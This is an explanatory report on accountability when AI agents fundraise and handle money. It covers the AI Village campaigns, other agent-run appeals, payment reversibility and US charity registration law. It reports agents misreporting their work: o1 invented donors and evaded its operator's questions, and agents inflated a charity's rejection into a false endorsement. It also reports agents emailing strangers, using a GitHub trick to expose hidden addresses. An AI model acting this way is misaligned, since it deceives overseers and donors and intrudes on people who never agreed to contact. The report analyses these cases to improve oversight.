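# Accountability when AI agents raise, hold and spend money

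## What happens when an AI agent raises, holds or spends money

An AI agent is a language model with tools and a goal that takes many steps without a person choosing each one. A chatbot drafts a fundraising letter for a person to send, while an agent with an email account, a web browser and a card number can also send the letter, open a donation page and buy advertising for the page. *Agentic AI and the Amplification of Legal Risk for Charities and NFPs* (2026), a bulletin for charities from the law firm Carters, distinguishes agents in a similar way, as systems that use their own outputs to take further action on somebody's behalf.

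Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agent products and avoided the dispute by listing properties that a product had to have. It had to work with little oversight, break a broad goal (the paper's example is "make money") into at least three tool uses on its own, change things outside the conversation, and handle vague instructions.

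An AI agent runs in a simple loop. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes this loop in the AI Village, a public experiment in which more than 15 agents, each with its own computer, pursue goals set by the nonprofit AI Digest. A server sends the model a prompt containing a description of its situation, its saved notes and the latest events. The model replies with one action, such as a click or a line of typing. The server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends the next prompt. Every 40 actions or so, the agent condenses recent events into its notes and loses some details. For example, an agent may never tweet again because its notes no longer mention its Twitter account. An agent's own memory is therefore a poor record of what it did with money, and the operator's log is a better one.

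The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent, gives it a goal and supplies its accounts. The developer is the company or group that trained the model that the agent runs on. In the AI Village, the operator is AI Digest, and the developers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Someone who tells ChatGPT to buy a pair of shoes is also an operator. The account holder is the person or organisation whose money or payment account the agent uses. This is often the operator, but an employee may run an agent that spends from the employer's card.

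### Asking, holding and paying

Asking for money, holding it and paying it out raise different questions, and different parties can do each of them in a single transaction.

When an agent raises money, the main questions are whether the appeal was true, whether donors understood who was behind it, and whether anyone had authorized it. An agent can mislead a thousand donors without handling any money. Holding money means controlling funds meant for someone else, so accountability depends on who can move the funds and who must replace them if they disappear. When an agent spends money, the main question is whether the account holder agreed to that payment, including its amount and recipient.

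Donors may also give money through an agent. In September 2026 the British anti-poverty charity Trussell received what it called the UK's first donation made entirely through an AI agent, according to Civil Society's *UK’s first donation made entirely through AI agent received by Trussell*. The payments company GoCardless built the system for a testing programme of the Financial Conduct Authority. In one conversation, a donor can ask an AI assistant about the charity, choose an amount and give bank details for a direct debit.

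### The path of a $25 donation

In spring 2026, an account named claude.opus.46.model, in *AI Village Turns 1*, asked the public for $5,000 for Doctors Without Borders (MSF). The appeal was on Every.org, an American fundraising website, and was part of the AI Village's second charity fundraiser. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that the first fundraiser brought in about $2,000 in 2025 and the second $510 in 2026. Suppose a reader of the appeal decides to give $25.

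The reader may have come across the link in a forum post by another agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which introduced itself as one of a group of AI agents run by AI Digest. The reader enters a card number on Every.org. Stripe, the payment processor, passes the charge to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it. The processing fee on an American Visa or Mastercard is 2.2% plus 30 cents, so a $25 donation loses 85 cents and leaves $24.15. The "0% platform fees" in the appeal covered only Every.org's own charge. A donor who pays from a bank account avoids the card fee, because Every.org absorbs the cost.

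The money now belongs to Every.org, which is itself a charity. Legally, the donor gave to Every.org and recommended that it pass the gift on to MSF, although the agent had written, as most people would, that every donation "goes directly to MSF". Every.org issues the receipt and has exclusive legal control of the $24.15. It could send the money to another cause if, for instance, MSF lost its tax-exempt status.

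Every.org usually approves the recommendation and pays out in batches. A charity that has connected its bank account through Stripe gets its money weekly, with no further fee. Other charities wait four to six weeks, and one of the slower routes costs another 1.5%, or 36 cents here. JustGiving also pays UK charities weekly.

The agent never held the money. It asked for donations, which Every.org held and paid out. Even so, seven parties could see some of the transaction or had some power over it.

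| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (Anthropic) | Text that passes through its model, if it monitors it; little of what follows on other websites | Access to the model |
| Operator (AI Digest) | The agent's messages, actions and screenshots | The agent's run, and its approaches to people |
| Fundraising platform (Every.org) | The account, the appeal and each gift | The appeal, the account and the payout |
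| Payment processor (Stripe) | The card, the amount and the identity of the charity it pays | The charge or the payout |
| Donor | The appeal and the receipt | The gift, before paying; afterwards, only by asking for a refund or disputing the charge |
| Charity (MSF) | Money received, and the donor's name if the donor shares it | Further fundraising in its name, by asking the platform to remove its profile |
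| Regulator | Registrations, filings and complaints | Unlawful appeals, usually after they have begun |

The operator has by far the best view of the agent, but it has no control over the $25 once the donor has paid. The parties who do control the money see very little of the agent. Even the operator's view is limited in practice. AI Digest requires agents to get approval before they contact people, though not before they reply to someone who wrote first, and it typically sends one to four steering messages a week after the goal is set. Binksmith concedes that the staff miss a great deal in the agents' output.

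A platform may not be able to tell that it is dealing with an agent. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 agents at the end of 2025 and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, cryptographically signed its requests so that websites could check where they came from. More of the agents, 20 of the 30, had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that run on their own had none.

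The charity sees even less. According to JustGiving's *What's a payment report?*, the company gives the charity the amounts and fees, the donor's details unless the donor asked to be anonymous, and the name of the fundraiser whose page brought in the gift. If the page is in an agent's name, the charity learns that name and has to find the operator itself.

Regulators address this indirectly, through the duties they place on charities. Britain's Fundraising Regulator expects those using AI to follow its ordinary code. *Putting public trust at the heart of AI in fundraising*, by the regulator's policy director, Winyard, lists the code's principles as being legal, open, honest and respectful.

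### How an agent gets access to money

The crudest way to let an agent spend money is to give it a card number, which it stores and types in at checkout. JPMorgan Chase was blocking such purchases in November 2026, while agents were already shopping with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). A card issuer can therefore refuse a payment its own customer wants. Stripe gets agents' purchases through with a single-use virtual card, but merchants complain that it counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept.

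Companies can also give the agent its own card. The financial technology firm Mercury launched one in August 2026, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reported, and by November PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) also named Ramp, Corpay and Sunrate. The company remains the account holder, but its statement shows the agent's spending separately from everyone else's, which makes it much easier to check later who bought what.

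A login gives an agent wider access. An agent using a browser signed in to its user's bank, shop or PayPal account can do much of what the user can do there, and the two may look the same to the website. In the 2025 index, ChatGPT Agent asked for approval at checkout, whereas Perplexity's Comet browser went ahead on its own once it had instructions.

Engineers have been trying to replace these borrowed credentials with narrower permissions. One is the mandate, a signed digital record of what an agent may pay for, up to what amount and for how long. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes two schemes for narrowing permissions. AP2 uses signed mandates tied to a particular checkout and produces signed receipts. ACP gives the agent a payment token restricted by amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry. A token good for $40 at one florist until six o'clock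 is of little use to a thief or to an agent that has strayed from its task, but it doesn't prevent the agent from buying the wrong flowers there.

An agent can also hold and spend money through a cryptocurrency wallet, which is software that holds the keys controlling the currency. Anyone or anything with the keys can send the funds, so an agent with sole possession of them can pay without approval from a bank, a platform or its operator. *TessIndex* (2026), a design for an agent identity system, distinguishes between a wallet belonging to the agent's creator, a wallet specific to the agent, and delegated custody. The design uses a compromise in which each agent has a dedicated wallet that its creator still controls.

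### Which payments can be reversed

A payment can be returned only if the recipient agrees to a refund or an intermediary forces the money back. Cards allow both. A cardholder who disputes a charge asks the issuing bank for a chargeback, which takes the money from the recipient's side. The *Refund policy* of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American charity, allows refunds to the original card within 180 days and to a bank account within 90 days. EDF usually accepts chargebacks made within the 180 days.

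Other recipients are stricter. PayPal Giving Fund (2024), which like Every.org takes legal control of a gift before passing it on, refunds donations only in exceptional circumstances. Every.org gives refunds only for fraud. A donor can still dispute the charge with the card issuer, and if the $25 has already reached the charity, Every.org may deduct the disputed sum from the charity's later payouts. The reversal then moves the loss to the charity, which had no part in the appeal and may have spent the money. Refund rights for bank payments vary by payment type and country. A British direct debit, such as the one in Trussell's system, comes with a guarantee that the bank will refund a payment taken in error.

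Cryptocurrency has no general equivalent of the chargeback. Once the network has confirmed a transfer, the sender must rely on the recipient to return the money, or on a court that can find the recipient. The issuers of some dollar-linked tokens can freeze them, but this helps only if they act before the recipient moves the money. A single mistaken instruction can therefore be very costly, as when an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger a large holding of tokens.

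### What accountability means

Accountability exists when an identifiable party can be made to explain what happened, correct it and bear the consequences. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) reports that the disciplines that use the word share no common definition, but this one is close to a standard account by the political scientist Mark Bovens. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) presents that account as a relationship in which an actor owes an explanation to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a charity's members, and the forum can question the actor, pass judgment and perhaps impose consequences. The definition used here lists correction separately because, when money is involved, a donor generally wants the $25 back more than an explanation.

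Accountability is easy to confuse with causing a harm, deserving blame for it, or being liable for it, which means having a legal duty to compensate for a loss or pay a penalty. An invented case shows how they differ. A rowing club sets an agent to raise money for flood victims, and the agent writes that a sponsor will double every gift, although there is no sponsor. A volunteer notices the sentence but leaves it alone because donations are rising. Two months later, a new treasurer receives a letter from the regulator.

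The agent caused the falsehood. The volunteer deserves the blame because he or she knew about it and kept quiet. The appeal went out in the club's name, so the club is most likely to owe refunds and any penalty. The treasurer did nothing wrong and owes nothing personally, but she has to explain the sentence, take it down and face the members if her answer is poor. Liability is one form of accountability, and the club can meet it without meeting the others. If the club kept no logs, it can refund every donor and still be unable to explain how the sentence got there.

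Sometimes an agent has no human treasurer who can be held to account. Nguyen and colleagues examined an incident involving OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, in which an agent attacked the volunteer maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code. The agent used a made-up human identity, and nobody could identify its operator. That left only the agent, which nobody can sue or punish. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The researchers argue that no amount of effort can produce accountability within such an arrangement, though they accept that the arrangement itself can change. Handling money often changes it by linking the agent to someone identifiable. Stripe checks a charity's identity before paying it, and a card has a named account holder. A crypto wallet need not be linked to a name, so the gap is likely to be widest there.

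Legislators, banks and card companies wrote their rules on the assumption that a person asks for money, holds it and pays it out, so the rules offer little direct guidance when software does these things. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that software acting for somebody creates legal consequences much as a human agent does, but without the means of identification and enforcement that developed around human agents. It cites two remedies from Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, which are to tie every agent to a legally responsible human or to make the agent a legal person with assets that a court can seize. In *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the British security think tank RUSI, Arzu Abbasova asks who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks the agent and never speaks to its owner.

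## Public fundraisers run by AI agents

Four fundraisers left enough of a public record to examine. Two took place in the AI Village, in 2025 and 2026. In the third, a British charity consultant let an agent collect sponsorship for his marathon. In the fourth, some 50 American institutions, many of them universities, had an agent write to their alumni and donors. The amounts raised ranged from $510 to about $2 million. They are a poor measure of the agents' skill, because people helped in every case and some donors plainly gave because they liked the idea of an AI fundraiser.

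### The AI Village in 2025

The AI Village grew out of a proposal by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo to give 100 agents a computer each and stream what they did. AI Digest tried the idea with four agents: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o. According to its timeline, AI Digest told them on 2 April 2025 to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as they could. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that the agents worked for about two hours a day over 30 days. AI Digest swapped in newer models as they came out, and by the end only Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained of the original four.

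Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* describes how the agents picked a charity. They searched the web and wrote documents about the candidates, while o1 built a comparison spreadsheet. They chose Helen Keller International, whose vitamin A programme saves a life for about $3,500 by the estimate they used. They later opened a second page, for Malaria Consortium, because restrictions on cross-border donations prevented supporters in the European Union from giving to the first.

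AI Digest gave each agent a Google Workspace account, which included an email address. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then created the first JustGiving page and a Twitter account. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to set up a JustGiving page at the same time but got stuck at the "I'm not a robot" checkbox. Viewers urged it to tick the box anyway, according to AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a history of the agent. Another Claude model wrote that history, which carries a warning about possible errors.

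Neither the agents nor AI Digest needed the charity's agreement. JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium* carries a notice that the charity had not consented to the appeal or reviewed its text. The page names the fundraiser as "Claude Sonnet", and the story introduces "the Agent Village team of AI agents" without mentioning AI Digest. A donor with a complaint would have had to work out alone which organisation was behind the page. Charity law determines whether anyone had to register before asking for money.

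The appeal closed on 9 May. In their final post, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, the agents reported $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and $503 from nine for Malaria Consortium. Together, the two totals were 28% of the agents' goal of raising $3,500 for each charity.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It tweeted regularly, answered questions from the public, sent a press release and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective giving. The other agents contributed little. GPT-4o kept pausing itself for reasons nobody could find, and its replacement, GPT-4.1, wrote incorrect reports about what the other agents were doing. o1 tried for six days to email a press release with an attachment, without success.

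Platforms also shut agents out. Assigned to Reddit, o1 tried to collect "karma", the points users earn for comments, so that it could later post the appeal in suitable forums. Reddit suspended it for being a bot before it could post the appeal. A login check kept o1 out of Twitter as well.

People both helped and hindered the agents throughout. Viewers could talk to the agents in a shared chat, where one suggested a profile picture for the Twitter account and another proposed matching donations at 200%, up to $60. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent a thank-you email for donors to an address it had made up, a person had to explain that debugging would not get it delivered. Staff urged the agents to stop writing progress trackers and do something else. Other viewers asked for video games, cat videos and maths lessons in Spanish, and the agents often did as asked.

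The same audience provided most of the money, as Tekofsky acknowledged a year later. The total is therefore weak evidence of what the agents could have raised from strangers. When o1 left in mid-April, its notes listed a total of $400, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes of 23 April listed $1,451 and $253 for the two pages. If both sets of notes were up to date, about two thirds of the final sum arrived in roughly a week. A few generous viewers could account for this, since a single £100 gift made up about half of the Malaria Consortium total at that point.

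The notes themselves are unreliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recorded a combined total of $1,678 next to two figures that add up to $1,704. More seriously, o1 invented donors. AI Digest's *o1* reports that when Binksmith asked about its strategy and its "major donors", the agent described three philanthropists and a family foundation. Asked for details, it replied that it was "not at liberty to confirm or deny any specific identities just yet." AI Digest, the operator, was watching the agent live and still received a false explanation, but it could check the answer against the donation pages and the logs far better than an ordinary donor could.

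The fundraiser also cost more than it brought in. The organisers put the cost of models and servers at about $3,700 a month, excluding staff time. They had set it up to find out what agents could do and never proposed it as an efficient way to raise money.

### The emails behind the outreach rule

During the 2026 fundraiser, agents needed approval before contacting people. This rule came after they had spent several months writing to strangers.

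In autumn 2025 AI Digest asked the agents to reduce global poverty and then to build a popular puzzle game. Over two weeks the Claude agents wrote about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. According to AI Digest, most contained factual errors, and most never arrived because the agents had invented the addresses.

The agents in the poverty project exaggerated one claim more each time they repeated it, as Kozobarich describes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. They had built a web page that checked people's eligibility for benefits, and Heifer International, an anti-hunger charity, turned it down with a polite and probably automated reply. The agents recorded the reply in their notes as evidence that the page was useful. They eventually told other organisations that Heifer's teams were using it to verify the eligibility of more than 100 million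 people. They were not asking for donations, but a false endorsement like this would be very effective in a charity appeal.

On 22 December AI Digest gave the agents a new goal, to do random acts of kindness and get confirmation that each one was appreciated. The agents sent thank-you emails. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), another summary by a Claude model, reports 157 acts by Christmas Day and one confirmed warm reply, from a business that repairs cane chairs. Claude Opus 4.5 had found that adding ".patch" to the web address of a change on GitHub, the code-sharing site, reveals the author's email address even when their profile hides it.

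It used this trick on Christmas Day to thank Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Pike responded furiously in public. Two other well-known programmers complained directly to the agents. Dan Abramov told them that spamming people was not kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote "Stop." The software developer Simon Willison reconstructed the episode from the Village's published logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025). He objected mainly to the lack of human review. Correct emails would have annoyed him as well, because they would still have taken up a stranger's time without a person deciding to send them.

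The next day, 26 December, AI Digest changed the agents' instructions to forbid unsolicited emails, and it soon extended the ban to comments and code contributions on GitHub. In a reply that Willison added to his article, Binksmith linked the change to Pike's experience and to a more negative public reaction than the team had expected. He conceded that the team should probably have acted when the agents began writing to organisations during the poverty project.

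The public anger therefore came before the rule, although the agents may have learned of the rule first. According to AI Digest's summary, Claude Opus 4.5 found both complaints at 18:10 on Christmas Day. But the logs that Willison recovered show that its email to van Rossum went out at 18:28, so van Rossum must have complained after that. When the agents discussed the two complaints, one of them wrote that the complaints validated "Adam's new policy", meaning Adam Binksmith's.

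An instruction is a fairly weak control. Willison at first thought that AI Digest should have disabled the email accounts, but then realised that an agent with a browser could register for a free account elsewhere, so the agents would need an instruction anyway. In mid-April 2026, during the second fundraiser, AI Digest added a tool that let agents ask staff to approve a message before sending it.

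Willison saw a few comments condemning Anthropic for the email to Pike, although Anthropic had no part in running the experiment. The email was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", and some readers evidently gave more weight to that name than to the email's link to the AI Village or its notice that the sender was an AI system.

### The AI Village in 2026

AI Digest repeated the fundraiser for the Village's first anniversary, with stronger models and for a similar number of hours. The agents chose MSF themselves, and Claude Opus 4.6 opened the donation page. Opus worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other agents in the Village spent the time playing a role-playing game they had built.

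| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Donors | 26 | 17 |
| Average per donor | $76 | $30 |
| Group chat | Open to viewers | Agents only |
| Main promotion | Twitter | Websites for AI agents |

The 2026 total comes from AI Digest. The Every.org page for claude.opus.46.model shows $505, which is $5 less. The other $5 may have gone through MSF's own donation page, which the agents also advertised.

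Tekofsky attributes the fall mainly to the audience. Fewer people followed the agents, partly because they could no longer join the chat, and by 2026 many people were using agents at work and found an AI fundraiser less novel. This explains the drop in donors, but the average gift fell even more steeply. If the 17 donors had each given as much as the average donor in 2025, the agents would have raised about $1,300. With so few donors, missing two or three generous viewers would be enough to account for the difference.

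The agents were more productive than in 2025. They made a 29-page campaign site, a trivia game about MSF, a memory game about medical supplies, two videos and a poem that would unlock at $500. Little of this reached possible donors, because most of the promotion went to other AI agents on sites such as The Colony, 4claw and ClawPrint. ClawPrint had 37 writers, but Claude Opus had written 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. Gemini 3.1 Pro eventually noticed that the agents were talking to themselves and made a list of threads to avoid.

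There are at least three explanations for this habit. Tekofsky points out that the agents had spent the previous week meeting agents outside the Village and continued in the same way. The outreach rule probably contributed. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, gemini-3-1-pro wrote that the agents had asked to post on Reddit, GitHub and the Effective Altruism Forum, and were using the sites where they were allowed to post while they waited. A bug also lost every request they made on the day the approval tool arrived. Kozobarich adds that the agents worried about whether people would trust an AI appeal. Their motto was "Verify the rails, not the custodians", and they put more work into ways of checking the donation links than into finding people to click on them.

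The rule probably didn't cost MSF much money. The fundraiser stood at $300 when AI Digest introduced the approval tool, and it raised another $210 afterwards. The agents' earlier mass emails had achieved almost nothing. According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents contacted more than 50 charities in the poverty project and got no replies, though the timeline evidently omits Heifer's. The rule did protect the people who would have received such emails.

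Even the agent sites seem to have produced a donation. One entry on the Every.org page is from another copy of Claude Opus 4.6 and "his principal", the person it works for, who had come across the Village's agents in an earlier project. An agent that persuades another agent may therefore get money from a human who has not read the appeal first.

The other comments on the page are mostly about the agents. One donor called them precious and told them to enjoy the process, and another wrote "Anything that thinks is my brother." Only one comment praised the choice of charity. These people might never have given to an ordinary appeal for MSF, in which case the agents brought in new money, but they might equally have given the same $30 to another cause.

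People kept helping the agents after the chat was closed. A supporter with the username Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible, and suggested that the agents make a game. Minuteandone also reported broken links and complained that the site's thank-you letter generator was misleading, since the agents had not written the letters. The agents fixed each problem quickly. Binksmith had to tell them that the 2025 total they were comparing themselves against was far too low. In its log, AI Digest credits much of the quality control to Minuteandone, a volunteer with no duty to continue.

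Tekofsky does not conclude that the newer models are worse at fundraising. She compares the Village to anthropology and says it cannot isolate the effect of any single change. Between the two appeals, AI Digest changed the models, the chat and the outreach rule, and public interest in agents also changed. A fair comparison would have required running the old and new models at the same time, with the same audience and rules.

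### Zosia and the London Marathon

Ben Cohen is a director of Good Innovation, a consultancy, and works on AI for charities. In March 2026 he built an agent called Zosia to raise sponsorship for his run in the London Marathon on 26 April. The money was for Dogs for Good, a charity that trains assistance dogs. Cohen is one of its trustees. He gave the agent a laptop, an email address, an X account, a website and a newsletter. He wrote in Civil Society's *Disruptors case study* that he then promised himself not to ask anyone for a donation once the agent was running.

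Supporters could pay to have Zosia rate their dog's name or write the dog's horoscope, or to make Cohen dye his hair. Cohen's donation page, *Ben's London Marathon for Dogs for Good*, shows £2,877.65 in donations plus £662.50 in Gift Aid, a British scheme that adds 25p to each pound a taxpayer gives. The Gift Aid implies that UK taxpayers gave at least £2,650, or 92% of the donations. Two days before the race, Civil Society's *Society Diary* (2026) reported that Cohen had passed his target and "caused a stir in the sector".

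Cohen credits the agent with every pound given after it went live. He stopped asking for donations himself, as he had promised, so the agent's effect is easier to isolate here than in the AI Village. But the appeal still centred on him. He was going to run 26.2 miles dressed as a dog, the page carried his name, and people in the charity world knew him and were talking about the project. Runners routinely raise money from people who know them, and some of Cohen's acquaintances would surely have sponsored him without Zosia. A rough test would be to compare the sum with what he had raised in earlier races, or with what other runners for Dogs for Good raised that day.

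Cohen has written that there were "misadventures" as well as results. A donor who encountered one would have known whom to ask, because the page named Cohen, said he had built Zosia, an AI agent, and stated his position at the charity. Neither AI Village page identified the people responsible as clearly, although the AI Village published far more about what its agents did from minute to minute.

### The universities' virtual engagement officer

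Version2, a commercial product from the American company Givzey, has raised the largest sum. It is an AI avatar, or "virtual engagement officer" in Givzey's terms, that texts and emails an institution's alumni and donors, sends them recorded videos and can have "handwritten" notes posted to them. Each institution names its avatar and tells donors that it is an AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025) reported that Version2 had raised $2 million across 50 institutions between October 2024 and July 2025.

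That figure is Givzey's own. It averages $40,000 per institution, but Bucknell University alone accounted for more than $250,000, an eighth of the total. Givzey's founder, Adam Martel, had expected $50,000 or $60,000 there at most, and he attributed the result to the quality of the donors Bucknell assigned to the agent. The College of William & Mary instead began with people who had never given or seemed unlikely to give much, so that a mistake would do little damage. Matthew Lambert, who runs its fundraising, thought the college would have raised more with better prospects.

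Both men may be right, but their explanation also weakens the headline figure. An agent that writes to generous donors will bring in large gifts, some of which those donors would have made anyway after the usual letter or call. The agent's work is also hard to separate from the staff's. At the Illinois Institute of Technology, its task is to warm up promising donors before a human gift officer takes over. If a donor exchanges texts with the avatar for three months and then gives $10,000 after lunch with the gift officer, an institution could reasonably credit either the avatar or the officer.

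The universities restrict what this agent can draw on more tightly than AI Digest or Cohen did with theirs. It uses only material the institution has approved and does not search the web. It does choose what to send and when. Susan Lewers, who supervises the avatar at Illinois Tech, does not read its messages in advance, just as she would not read a human colleague's. She described panicking briefly when the avatar made an end-of-year video and texted it to everyone on its list before she had seen it, though the video turned out to be fine.

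Lewers gets a weekly report from the agent on whom it contacted and what it plans to do next. She also added her own phone number and personal email address to its donor list, so that she receives what donors receive. The second check is much better because it shows her the actual messages. An agent can leave things out of its own report, or invent them, as o1 did when Binksmith asked about its donors. But the check covers only messages sent to the whole list, so it would miss a bad answer to one person's question.

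Lewers reported no major problems and no complaints, and Martel gave an opt-out rate of 0.1%. People aged 50 to 70 responded most, which surprised Givzey. Many said they had not heard from their university in 15 or 20 years. Martel doubted this was literally true and took it to mean that nobody there had engaged with them. The avatar's novelty may have mattered less to them than getting replies to their messages.

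None of the four fundraisers had a control group, and the universities could set one up most easily. William & Mary had more than 30,000 donors in a year and enough staff for meaningful contact with about 10,000. It could randomly assign half of the remaining 20,000 to the agent, leave the rest with the usual mailings and compare what the two groups had given after a year. The effect of novelty would be harder to measure, because the obvious test, sending the same messages to some donors under a human name, would deceive them about who was asking for their money.

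## Who counts as the fundraiser in charity law

In most American states, a charity must register before it asks the public for money, and so must anyone it pays to do the asking. Adler & Colvin, a California law firm, counts about 40 such states plus the District of Columbia. Perlman & Perlman's *Charitable Solicitation Registration and/or Filing Requirements* (2025) shows that four of the 40 register only certain charities. Texas, for instance, requires only veterans' and public safety groups to register. Five more states, including Iowa and Vermont, register paid fundraisers but not charities, and the remaining five, including Delaware and Montana, register neither.

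These rules apply to whoever solicits. Even if an AI agent writes the appeal, picks the recipients and sends it, a person or organisation must still be named on the form, and will pay the fees and answer letters from the attorney general.

### What counts as a solicitation

The New York State Senate's *Section 171-A* defines soliciting as requesting a contribution "directly or indirectly", through any medium. The request can be express or implied, and it counts even if nobody gives. California's definition, in Public.Law's *CA Gov't Code Section 12581.2*, covers any "request, plea, entreaty, demand, or invitation" to give money or property, or an attempt at one. The appeal must also have a link to charity, such as a charity's name used as an inducement or a statement that part of the gift will serve a charitable purpose. North Dakota's definition is a little narrower, covering a request "to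 the public or member of the public", according to the legal database Counsel Stack.

None of the three definitions requires a human to be involved in the request. An agent's tweet with a donation link is a solicitation, just as a person's would be. In California, even o1's failed attempts over six days to email a press release might count, if the release asked for money.

The definitions also cover things few people would consider asking for donations. New York includes any advertisement saying that a purchase will benefit a charity, so if an agent runs a T-shirt shop and promises a tenth of the price to a food bank, its sales page is a solicitation. Adler & Colvin warn that an application to a foundation may also be a solicitation, and that an independent grant writer may have to register. New York exempts "an individual" hired only to draft applications to government agencies and tax-exempt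 charities. A company selling an AI grant writer is not an individual, so on a literal reading it cannot use the exemption.

In American charity law, a professional solicitor is usually a firm that charities pay to ask for money, not a lawyer, as a solicitor is in England. New York uses the term only for a person who works for such a firm.

### Paid fundraisers in three states

New York, California and North Dakota all regulate people and firms that raise money for pay, but they draw the category differently.

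| | New York | California | North Dakota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be one | An individual, organization, group, association, partnership or corporation | An individual, corporation, unincorporated association or other legal entity | An individual, organization, association, partnership, corporation or limited liability company |
| Statutory name | Professional fund raiser | Commercial fundraiser | Professional fundraiser |
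| Paid adviser who does not ask for money | Separate category (counsel) | Separate category (counsel) | Also a professional fundraiser |
| Effect of percentage pay | None on the category | Turns counsel into a commercial fundraiser | None on the category |
| Effect of custody | Turns counsel into a professional fund raiser | Turns counsel into a commercial fundraiser | Not part of the definition |

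Fundraising counsel plan a campaign or write its materials but don't ask for donations or control the money. California requires counsel to register but not to post a bond. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Commercial Fundraiser*, the state made the distinction between counsel and commercial fundraisers stricter in 2016 because some fundraisers were classifying themselves as counsel to avoid telling donors who they were and how much their campaigns cost.

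California also defines control of the money broadly. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, control includes a right to veto payments from an escrow account and a financial benefit from another company that holds the donations. A software vendor could acquire such a veto without noticing, for example if its agent checks a charity's payouts and can block one that looks wrong. The vendor would then arguably control the funds and be a commercial fundraiser.

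New York requires a professional fundraiser to apply under oath, pay $800 a year and post a $10,000 bond, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 173*. Anyone with a claim over misconduct in the fundraising appeal can recover from the bond. The fundraiser must keep its books for at least three years after the contract ends, and a wilful violation is a misdemeanor. Each professional solicitor it employs must register separately for $80, under penalties for perjury, according to Justia's *2021 New York Laws* (2021). The attorney general can give an unregistered fundraiser 15 days' notice to register or stop. The state treats ignoring the notice as a continuing fraud on its people, according to FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Executive Law*.

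The California Attorney General's *California Code of Regulations* requires the fundraiser to pay $500 a year and post a $25,000 bond. The fundraiser also needs a written contract for each campaign and must notify the state at least ten working days before the campaign starts, or by the first day if the appeal is for disaster victims. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2015), which sets out the statute as California amended it that year, requires the notice to name the person who directs and supervises the work, so a human must be named however independently an AI agent works.

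The contract must also say that the charity controls and approves the content and frequency of every solicitation. That is hard to promise if an agent decides whom to text and when. The charity could meet this requirement reasonably well by approving a library of messages and setting a weekly maximum, but not if it lets the agent improvise.

Some states treat universities, such as those using Version2, leniently. California exempts educational institutions from registration and reporting, although the regulation doesn't mention their vendors. North Dakota does not count an organisation that raises money for a college as a charitable organisation. A professional fundraiser there is someone who works for a charitable organisation, so it seems that a vendor that writes to a university's alumni in Fargo also does not have to register.

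### When an online appeal reaches into a state

Adler & Colvin note that many states' laws, read strictly, would require a charity with an online donation page to register there, because people in all 50 states can open the page. State charity officials proposed a more workable rule in *The Charleston Principles* (2001), which the board of their national association, NASCO, approved as advice. Only Tennessee and Colorado had made the principles binding, according to a handout by the law firm Venable (2014). Connecticut follows them without having enacted them, according to the State of Connecticut's *Online solicitations for in-state and out-of-state charity organizations*.

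Under the principles, a charity that solicits online in its home state must register there, even if it hires another organisation to run the website, according to the D.C. Bar. In any other state, the charity must register if its offline activities there would require it, if it specifically targets people there, or if it receives gifts from there on a "repeated and ongoing" or "substantial" basis. Adler & Colvin point out that the principles define neither term and predate Facebook, and that state regulation has largely not caught up.

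According to Venable's *State Registration Requirements for Nonprofit Fundraising* (2014), an email counts as targeting a state if the sender knew or should have known that the recipient lived there. A charity that uses an agent can easily meet that condition by accident. Suppose a food bank registered only in Ohio gives an agent 3,000 names and email addresses. The agent looks people up to personalise the messages and finds that 140 live in Florida. It then sends each of those 140 an email that mentions the hurricane season and asks for $20.

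Nobody at the food bank knew about the 140, but Florida would have a strong argument that the food bank should have known, because an employee who had read the same profiles would have known and the agent's log records what it found. The safest precaution is to remove out-of-state addresses before the agent gets the list. Telling the agent to skip them is easier, but the AI Village showed how weak a control an instruction can be.

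### Charities, professional fundraisers and volunteers in Britain

England and Wales have no register of paid fundraisers like New York's. The law there relies more on the charity and on its written agreements with the people who raise money for it.

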